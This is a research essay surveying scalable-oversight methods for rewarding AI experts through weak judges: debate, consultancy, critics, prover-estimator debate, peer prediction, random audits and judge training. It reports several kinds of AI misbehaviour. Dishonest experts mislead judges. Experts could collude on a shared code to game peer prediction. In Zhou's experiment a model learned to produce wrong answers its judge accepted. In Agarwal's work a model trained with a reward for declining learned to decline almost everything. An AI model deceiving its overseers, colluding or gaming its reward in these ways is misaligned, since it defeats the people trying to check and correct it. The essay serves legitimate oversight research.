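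Hiding the story also changed what the experiments measured. Parrish and colleagues isolated the effect of the arguments by comparing judges who had only quotations with judges who had both quotations and arguments. In the later studies, judges who heard no expert had no quotations either, so the improvement from debate could have come from the quotations or the arguments. Kenton and colleagues point to an additional test by Khan's team in which judges did better with quotations alone than with both, as Parrish and colleagues had found. The studies may appear to conflict because judges benefit from seeing the right passages, and in the earlier experiments the quotations had already provided them.

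Even so, someone has to find those passages, and an opponent is useful for that. In 52% of the consultancies that misled Michael and colleagues' judges, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent with the same text would have a reason to quote that evidence. Debate may therefore be a good way to search a document the judge doesn't have. This doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and still can't tell who is right.

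### Tasks with nothing to quote

The tasks that Kenton and colleagues added, with no hidden article, test this more directly. With an article to quote from, debate beat unaided guessing for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although simply giving the judge the article was better still. On mathematics, logic and other text questions without an article, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden article |
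|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself | Worse |

The team read twelve logic puzzles on which its strongest judge had chosen the wrong debater. In eleven of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, as the theory requires, but the judge had not recognised it.

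Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges lacked practice, since developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. If so, training them to judge debates might help.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate beat consultancy on every task, perhaps as much because consultancy is a weak baseline as because debate works well. The consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts him, so a judge who believed everything he said would score 50%. A real AI system would usually argue for its own best answer, and its accuracy would often be above 50%. Michael and colleagues defend the set-up as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge can't distinguish true answers from false ones. It is a reasonable stress test, but outperforming consultancy doesn't show that debate is better than asking one ordinary expert.

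Part of debate's advantage comes merely from hearing both sides. In double consultancy, two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael compared all three procedures:

| Questions | Single consultancy (%) | Double consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Harder | 56.7 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both sets of questions. On the easier questions, adding a second consultant accounted for 8.7 of those points, so the experts' replies to each other added almost nothing. On the harder questions, the second consultant accounted for 5.3 points and the replies for the other 3.7. Rebuttal may therefore matter more as questions get harder, though 3.7 points is a modest difference.

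Another remedy is to let the expert choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant argues for the answer he believes. In open debate, one expert chooses an answer and an opponent has to defend the other. Kenton and colleagues studied both by selecting from their records the cases where an expert's assigned answer matched the one the model would have given. The model's own choice was right 88% of the time on tasks with an article, 84% on text tasks without one, and 71% on tasks with images.

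In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some more of the right ones. As a result, open consultancy had higher overall accuracy on tasks with an article.

The higher accuracy can mislead someone setting up a reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert chooses the right answer 88% of the time. A judge in open consultancy accepts 95% of the expert's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while a judge in open debate accepts 88% and 50%. The first judge is correct 84.8% of the time and the second 83.4%. But each extra point of expert accuracy raises the expert's acceptance rate by only 0.05 points in the consultancy, compared with 0.38 in the debate. The consultancy judge is accurate almost entirely because the expert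 is already right, and rewarding the expert based on his verdicts would do little to keep it accurate.

### A critic who is free to agree

Open debate still forces one expert to attack an answer that is usually right. A critic who is allowed to agree avoids this problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues had language models write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. A critic can also report problems that don't exist, so somebody still has to check its critiques.

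Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested such a critic on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. Programs or answer keys supplied the ground truth.

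The researchers compared macro-F1 scores rather than plain accuracy, because a judge who approves everything can score well on accuracy when most solutions are right. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 80% accurate but never catches an error. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 score for spotting right solutions with the F1 score for spotting wrong ones. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 for the first and zero for the second, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44.

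| Task | Expert and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

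Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. The result for Gemini 3 Flash as a judge is striking because it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself. Checking whether a proposed rule fits a puzzle's examples is easier than discovering the rule, and the critic could point to where the rule failed.

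Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that the successful pairings met and the others did not:

- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution.
- The judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check, instead of summarising them as testimony.

Unlike the first condition, the more familiar comparison between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them does not predict the outcome. The stronger model was better at checking than producing in every pairing, but this did not help when the judge could already check solutions about as well. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better.

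To examine the second condition, the researchers looked at what judges did before reaching a correct verdict. With a critic present, the successful judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the cases they reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Having a second opinion apparently led these two judges to check less for themselves.

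The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law. In every pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The three successes also involved the most capable pairings, so general capability could explain the results instead.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. Judges who saw the rebuttals as well gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Someone who only needs to score answers could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the debate. First, they could test whether the critic outperforms the judge on practice problems with known answers, and read some verdicts to see whether the judge is checking anything. The experiment did not train an expert on the scores, so it does not show what rebuttals might contribute to training.

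### Flaws that nobody can find

All of these procedures need an expert who can locate the error. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020), describes debates in which neither debater could do so. People debated physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and dishonest debaters sometimes built long arguments out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

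Suppose a dishonest expert presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to examine only one step. An honest opponent who can't find the false step has to guess, and will usually pick a sound one. If the judge accepts arguments that nobody has refuted, the dishonest expert wins, even without knowing where the error is. If the judge rejects long arguments on principle, he also rejects sound ones, and long sound arguments are one of the main reasons for consulting an expert.

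Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a few quotations usually settled the question and debaters had little need for long chains of reasoning. It is a greater worry in something like a 200-page proof.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One expert, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that his probability for it is too high or too low. The experts break that claim down in the same way, until they reach a question simple enough for the judge.

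In the 100-step argument, an estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. If he suspects there is one error, he might give every step a 99% chance of being right. If errors were independent, the conclusion would then have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A prover who also doesn't know where the error is can't pick a step where she should expect to beat his estimate.

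The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest expert can win such a debate with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. In the same example, if all 100 steps were sound, raising each estimate from 99% to 100% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%, so an honest expert would have to win an argument over one percentage point. The proof does not cover true claims whose only known arguments are this sensitive to small changes.

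The theorem also assumes experts who have learned to play the game well and a judge who can settle the simplest questions. Training may not produce such experts, and Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles show that a judge can fail at steps that look simple. It is still unknown how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

### Letting the experts settle it themselves

If the judge is the weak point, one option is to give him less to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts try to resolve their disagreement. Each expert begins with an answer and an argument. In every round, both read the other's argument and look for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then the judge gives a verdict.

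The researchers tested this on very hard multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, keeping only those where the two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. On average across the pairs of experts and the benchmarks, accuracy was as follows:

| Procedure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 57.0 |
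| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The better expert's first answer, no judge | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two experts at random, and worse than letting them argue separately. The exchange of attacks seems to have hindered judges this weak. Working together raised accuracy by 12.9 points over debate, but this advantage disappeared with a stronger judge, GPT-4.

The last row weakens the case for the method, because an asker who ignored the judge and always trusted the better expert would have been right slightly more often. He would first have to know which expert was better, though. The results also varied widely between pairs of experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution reached 67.6%, above the better expert's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, well below the better expert's 64.4%. GPT-4o switched answers very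 readily, in both directions.

As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed, whether the answer was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that experts are broadly honest and follow their instructions, and say that debate would be just as vulnerable if they weren't. Their claim about debate seems too hasty, since debate is meant for experts who care only about winning, and Michael and colleagues' judges saw through most of the dishonest ones. Two experts who are both rewarded when the judge accepts their answer could agree on whatever is easiest to defend.

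## Setting the reward so that helping pays

A second expert helps only if the rewards favour the truth. If an expert cares only about its score, its best honest answer must score higher, on average, than its best misleading answer to the same question.

### An accurate judge can still pay for lies

As with open consultancy, a judge can be right most of the time without meeting this condition. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer the expert chooses. In the paper's experiment with school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose whether to argue for a right or a wrong answer. It argued for the right one more than 90% of the time, but under OpenTrust it would have earned the full reward for the wrong answers too.

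Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the reward for honesty directly. The experimenters have an expert argue for the true answer and note the probability, p_true, that the judge finally gives it. They then start afresh, have the same expert argue for the false answer, and note the probability, p_false, that the judge gives that one. The agent score difference is

log p_true − log p_false.

If the judge believes the honest expert with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability (using natural logs) is about 0.29, and honesty earns the higher reward. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the difference is zero. The measure is closely related to the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, but it uses the judge's degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no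 verdicts.

In a hypothetical case, a judge assigns a 30% probability to the true answer and 70% to the false one before hearing any arguments. A lone consultant can raise the true answer to 60% by arguing for it, or the false answer to 85% by arguing for that instead. In the table, the expert's score is the probability that the judge finally assigns to the expert's answer.

| Procedure | Score for the true answer (%) | Score for the false answer (%) | Advantage of the truth (points) |
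|---|---|---|---|
| The judge hears no argument | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Lone consultant | 60 | 85 | −25 |
| Expert facing an opponent | 75 | 35 | +40 |

The honest consultant moves the judge by 30 points and the lying one by only 15, so the truth is more persuasive. Lying still earns the consultant 25 points more, because the judge started out favoring the false answer. If the consultant argued for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the true answer would rise from 30% to 37.5%, but the reward would still favor lying.

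With an opponent, telling the truth earns the expert a reward 40 points higher than lying does. If two identical debaters argued simultaneously, the lie would end at 25%, since the judge would read the same exchange whichever side the expert took. The 35% allows for some advantage from speaking order or skill.

Telling the truth can earn a higher reward on average even if lying earns more on some questions. Suppose telling the truth earns 40 points more than lying on 90 questions, and lying earns 25 points more on the other ten. The average advantage of telling the truth is 33.5 points, but an expert who can tell the two kinds of question apart will lie on those ten. For this reason, Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases.

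They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the experts. To avoid infinite values they replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors. Their formula for it simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, which allows a conversion into percentage points:

| Procedure | Score difference | Advantage of the truth (points) |
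|---|---|---|
| The judge hears no argument | 1.235 | 62 |
| One argument from one expert | 1.229 | 61 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.283–0.367 | 14–18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366–1.423 | 68–71 |

Debate did best, but it scored only six to nine points above a judge who heard no arguments and could evidently solve most of the problems alone. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that consultancy did badly because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants were also given different instructions, under which their arguments needn't be correct, so the questioning may not be the cause. The models in this experiment lied only on request, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might be better at it.

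How much a given difference affects an expert depends on how strongly it pursues the reward. Sudhir and colleagues model the share of honest answers as

e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β)),

where D is the score difference and β is small for an expert that responds strongly. In the invented case D is −0.5 for the lone consultant and 0.8 with an opponent. At β = 1, the expert would be honest 38% of the time in the first arrangement and 69% in the second. At β = 0.1, the figures are under 1% and over 99.9%.

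### Cheap talk and verifiable claims

Economists have studied when a listener can learn anything from an interested party. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists call cheap talk, where the expert can say anything at no direct cost and the listener can't check it. In equilibrium the expert reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. More information gets through when the two parties want similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

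In a simple version of the model, a surgeon learns how much treatment would suit a patient, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. The patient wants exactly that amount, but the surgeon wants him to have ten points more. He can't trust the exact numbers she gives, because if he did, she would add ten to each. But she can credibly tell him whether the value is above or below 30, and he then chooses the middle of that range, 15 or 65. When the true value is 30, she would like him to choose 40, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to misreport on either side of 30. If she wanted only two points more, she could credibly sort patients into as many as five ranges, but if she wanted 25 points more, he could learn nothing from her.

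Experts A and B can credibly tell a listener less than this surgeon can, because the surgeon at least wants patients with greater needs to have more treatment. B wants the judge to accept B's answer whether or not it is true, and will say whatever makes that more likely. A judge who understands this learns nothing from what B says. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the two extremes: complete honesty is possible when expert and listener have the same interests, but when one's gain is always the other's loss, the listener might as well ignore the expert. Adding a rival doesn't help much if the rival can also lie without penalty. If A says that one operation in 20 goes wrong and B says one in 200, the judge knows no more than before.

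*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which experts can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the clinic can either show its complication records or withhold them. An asker who knows that the records exist can assume the worst whenever the clinic withholds them. A clinic with a complication rate of 1 in 200 will then show its records so that nobody mistakes it for one with a rate of 1 in 20, and the asker can infer that clinics that withhold their records have high rates. This works only if the asker knows what a clinic might be withholding.

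Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between experts could protect a less sophisticated listener. They found that competition isn't generally enough, but that it can reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for prior knowledge and scepticism if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who build on this work, explain that some expert must want the truth known, whatever it is. If the records show 1 in 20, A has both a motive to inform the judge and the proof, and if they show 1 in 200, B does.

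For this to work in the surgery case, both experts must have access to the records, the judge must be able to understand them once he sees them, and the experts' interests must conflict on the point in question. The last requirement fails easily. If A and B both worked for clinics that sell laser surgery, neither would want to mention how many patients need glasses again after a few years, even if they competed on price.

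The debate experiments fit this picture reasonably well. Verified quotations are a form of disclosure, and in Kenton and colleagues' tests debate helped most when there was an article to quote. Arguments about mathematics or logic aren't pure cheap talk either, because a skilled enough judge can check them, so whether a claim is verifiable depends partly on the judge.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an expert according to how well its answer helps predict another expert's answer, so nobody has to check whether either answer is true. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method to language models.

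Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their slides with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, and even the person who set the question got it wrong. Somebody who knows that the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but somebody who believes it is three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four.

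In the simplest mechanism in the slides, Alice and Bob therefore each give an answer and predict the other's. Alice ranks above Bob if she predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers. Nothing stops them from lying, though. One attempted fix rewards each of them for predicting the other and for being hard to predict. Alice can exploit this by predicting Bob as well as she can and giving her own answer at random.

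The next attempt drops the separate predictions. Alice and Bob only answer the question, and a third party, Carol, estimates how likely Bob's answer is before and after reading Alice's. Alice earns a reward if reading her answer improves Carol's prediction. Now a random answer earns nothing, but the scheme has other weaknesses:

- Carol has to be honest and interpret the answers well. The designers respond by rewarding her for accurate predictions.
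- If Alice knows something that helps to predict nobody else's answer, she earns nothing by revealing it. The designers would make the group large and varied, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows.
- Alice, Bob and Carol could collude. A large and varied group makes this harder too.

The slides describe the last two remedies as closer to heuristics than robust solutions. The second weakness is especially a problem for an asker, who may be consulting Alice because nobody else knows what she knows.

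In the final mechanism, any number of experts answer, and one or more models in Carol's role act as predictors. For each other expert and each predictor, Alice receives

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

If Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's answer from 20% to 40%, she earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, she loses the same amount. Alice doesn't have to agree with Bob to earn a reward. A good explanation of why the circle turns four times could help a predictor see why Bob would say three.

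Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem for this mechanism. If everyone starts from the same beliefs about how the answers are related, then honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from honesty, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. This again follows from the data-processing inequality. With accurate predictors, Alice's average reward from Bob is the mutual information between her answer and his, and she can't raise that by distorting her answer. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with the same reward. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no" and the predictors knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well.

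Real experts don't share all their beliefs. A second theorem, which is new, allows their beliefs to differ within limits and shows that honesty is still nearly optimal with enough experts and predictors. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and neither reading someone else's answer nor adopting someone else's beliefs changes any relevant probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. The theorem then requires about 1,470 experts and as many predictors to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments with four experts and one predictor are far from meeting the proof's conditions.

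In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, roughly sixty times smaller than the model in training. They used over 37,000 questions with known answers only to measure accuracy. Training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive fine-tuning, and did better than training on a conventional judge's scores, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

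Small predictors also did surprisingly well at telling honest models from deceptive ones, even when the models were more than a hundred times their size. Conventional judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger than themselves. Qiu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the predictor to a juror. A weak juror depends on a witness more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so a misleading witness does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and receives a lower score. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

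The scores indicated less reliably whether an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be small, but that doesn't explain the negative sign. Across subjects, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

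Collusion is the larger threat. The theorem covers only experts who report or distort the answer they would honestly have given, not experts who coordinate on something else. Suppose two honest experts each say "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of questions. Their average reward is 0.19. If they secretly followed a shared code unrelated to the truth, and the predictor couldn't infer the code from the question, they would always agree and their average reward would be 0.69.

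Qiu and colleagues tested a milder form, in which up to three of the four models were deceptive. A predictor with seven billion parameters gave the deceptive models higher scores once they made up half the group. A much smaller predictor still scored the honest models higher at that point, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Experts can also make the same mistake without colluding. If they all learned it from the same textbooks, their honest answers still predict one another, and the mechanism cannot detect the error. This is especially likely among copies of one language model.

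### Random review

An asker with the resources to have only some answers judged carefully has to decide which ones. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which an expert answers and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a careful check. The auditor needs an incentive too. If penalties make the expert honest, the auditor finds few errors, and looking for them stops being worth the effort. The expert can then go back to cutting corners.

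Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching a wrong answer, loses 5 for a false alarm and loses 1 for every check, while the expert gains 2 from cutting a corner and loses 10 if the auditor catches it. In the simplest model, the two sides reach equilibrium when the expert is honest 60% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of the answers. Doubling the expert's penalty halves the checking to 10% and leaves honesty at 60%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises honesty to 76%. This equilibrium is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training.

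They also propose a procedure that discourages the auditor from staying silent about errors. The judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random sample of those it doesn't. The sample is drawn after the expert has answered and the auditor has decided whether to flag the answer, and neither knows which answers were drawn. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both the expert and the auditor can lose reward.

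The sample also lets the asker estimate how many answers are wrong. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. The judge then reviews a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 9 wrong. Each of those 9 stands for ten answers, so the estimate is

60 + 9 × 10 = 150 wrong answers, or 15%.

Pooling the reviewed answers without this weighting would overstate the error rate at 36% (69 wrong out of 190), because the auditor picked out the suspicious ones. The estimate of 150 is rough, since sampling chance alone could plausibly put the figure anywhere between about 100 and 200. If the judge had reviewed only 9 of the unflagged answers, each error among them would have counted as a hundred.

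These figures estimate how many answers the judge would find wrong, which can differ from how many are wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 81 sampled answers that passed review were wrong in ways the judge couldn't see. The estimate would still be 150, though the real number would be nearer 350. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the errors the judge can't see. Random review helps indirectly by cutting the number of reviews from 1,000 to 190, which lets the asker give the judge the sources and more time.

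Review doesn't guarantee that honesty is rewarded either. In the example, if the judge's verdicts are all correct, he catches 69 of the 150 wrong answers, or 46%. To make honesty the better choice, the penalty then has to be more than about 2.2 times what the expert gains from a wrong answer. With a fallible judge, the reward can favour wrong answers. Suppose he condemns 60% of the wrong answers he reviews and 40% of the right ones, but a poor auditor sends him 40% of all wrong answers and 80% of all right ones. He then penalises 24% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can fail in this way, but they have not tested it. Their main experiments used programming problems, with software tests supplying the verdicts.

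### Correct answers that don't help

Those experiments also show how a reward for avoiding errors can make an expert less useful. The expert, a small coding model, could submit a program or decline. With adaptive rewards, the share of problems on which it submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. On a different set of problems, the model trained with adaptive rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall. In another variant, a model trained alone with a reward for declining learned to decline almost everything. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so repeat runs may give different figures.

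How often an expert should decline depends on how much errors harm the asker. Agarwal and colleagues value a correct answer at 1, an undetected error at −1 and declining at 0.1. If nobody checks the answer, the expert should give it only when it is more than 55% likely to be right. For an asker who would lose 9 from an undetected error, the threshold is 91%, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right would help the first asker but not the second.

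An expert can also answer correctly without helping. "Laser surgery carries some risk" is true and would pass any review, but it doesn't help the person with the glasses. Nor does a perfect account of the complication rate if the person mainly wants to know when they can go swimming again. The basic score difference doesn't capture this because it compares a true answer with a false one. Sudhir and colleagues say it could be extended by giving each answer a value instead of a true-or-false label. The condition would then be that more valuable answers score higher. But somebody has to supply the values, and an outside judge may know as little about the asker's wishes as about the surgery.

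Peer prediction is not an obvious substitute. An answer that fits one person's dread of surgery may not help much in predicting what other experts would advise, so it may earn a smaller reward than a generic one. Qiu and colleagues suggest including people among those who answer, so that the group represents human preferences, but a group's preferences can differ from the asker's.

On this part of the question, the asker knows more than the expert. The asker knows, or can work out, whether saving $1,000 is worth a 1-in-200 risk, but the expert has to ask. An expert rewarded only for verified facts has no reason to ask. The asker could write down what matters to them before reading any answer, and the judge could then score whether the answer addresses it. That would at least keep the expert from choosing the criteria, although people often discover what they want only after seeing the options.

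## Training the judge

All of these rewards depend on a judge's verdict, so a better judge would improve them all. Training can teach a judge to use evidence well, but it can't supply a fact that nobody shows him. Suppose he practises on a thousand cases about eye clinics and finds out after each one whether the advice was right. He may learn that a confident tone is weak evidence and that clinics with few complications usually publish their figures, but he still won't learn what a clinic's private records contain.

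### Practice, feedback and stated confidence

Sam Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, outline how to train a judge for debates. The judge practises in a field where the experimenters know the answers and tell him whether each verdict was correct. He may refuse to side confidently with either expert if neither makes a good case.

Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate. They could collect only a limited number of debates, so they wanted judges to learn from their mistakes quickly. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges five weeks of practice with seven batches of questions. Over the next four weeks, each judge answered 47 more questions without feedback, so that further learning wouldn't affect the results.

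Both teams asked judges for a probability instead of a choice between two answers. Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so a judge gets his best average score by stating what he really believes. The table shows why, using a judge who thinks answer A has a 70% chance of being right. The last column shows a simpler rule, in which his score is the probability he gave to the right answer.

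| Confidence he states in A | Log score if A is right | Log score if A is wrong | Average log score | Average under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −1.35 | 0.68 |

The simpler rule rewards exaggeration, so the judge would score best by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that he would score worse by claiming 95% confidence than by admitting to 70%, or even to complete ignorance.

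The judge can use the same score to decide when to ask for more evidence. If another round would leave him at either 90% or 50%, with equal chances, his expected score would rise from −0.88 to −0.73. That gain of 0.15 points is well above the 0.05 points he loses for an extra round, so he should ask for one.

A proper scoring rule gets a judge to report his beliefs honestly, but the beliefs can still be wrong. Calculating the score also requires the correct answer, so an asker can use the rule in practice sessions but not on the questions he wants answered. The incentive in Michael and colleagues' study was fairly mild, since the score determined a judge's place on a leaderboard but not his pay.

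### What practice might fix

There is little direct evidence that practice improves human judges. Michael and colleagues gave feedback to every judge, so they had no untrained judges for comparison, and Khan and colleagues' main results come from after the practice weeks. The studies do show that judges have room to improve. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, average accuracy was 84%, but the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the two best made no mistakes in 36 debates.

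Many of the mistakes look avoidable. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest expert. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing his mind. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round in both of these early-stopping cases. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates, and in nearly half of them the honest expert also failed to use important evidence, which more practice for the judge would not fix.

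Judges also need to learn how much to trust their own confidence. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident in debates. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An asker could therefore withhold the reward when the judge is unsure, but the expert would then learn nothing from the hardest questions.

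Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. Training it to predict only the correct answer improved its judging, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made its judging worse. Putting four solved examples in GPT-4-Turbo's prompt raised its accuracy by about six percentage points. Bowman reports that accuracy rose from 73% to 78% for a judge based on Anthropic's Claude 2, but the debaters were training at the same time, so the judge's own training may not explain the whole increase.

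### Answering before reading the expert's answer

A judge who starts from the expert's answer may end up checking only whether it looks right. One remedy is to make the judge commit to his own answer before using the expert's, and accept the expert's answer only if the two match.

Zhou (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem and judged them itself. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A program checked the model's answers against the correct ones, which were not used in the judging or the training.

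On 1,319 test problems, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct stayed near 20%, so the model had become better at writing wrong answers that passed. In one run, the judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. By the acceptance formula, each extra point of accuracy then raised the acceptance rate by 0.06 points, down from 0.31. The accepted wrong answers were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter than before, so padding doesn't explain why they passed. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated in this way.

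Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the expert's answer if unsure, was not enough. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the expert's answer was still in the prompt. That means it accepted roughly one wrong answer, but a larger test supports this result. On all 1,319 problems, a judge that never saw the expert's answer while solving them accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

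This stricter version also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The expert's accuracy hardly improved, though, so a trustworthy reward was not enough by itself.

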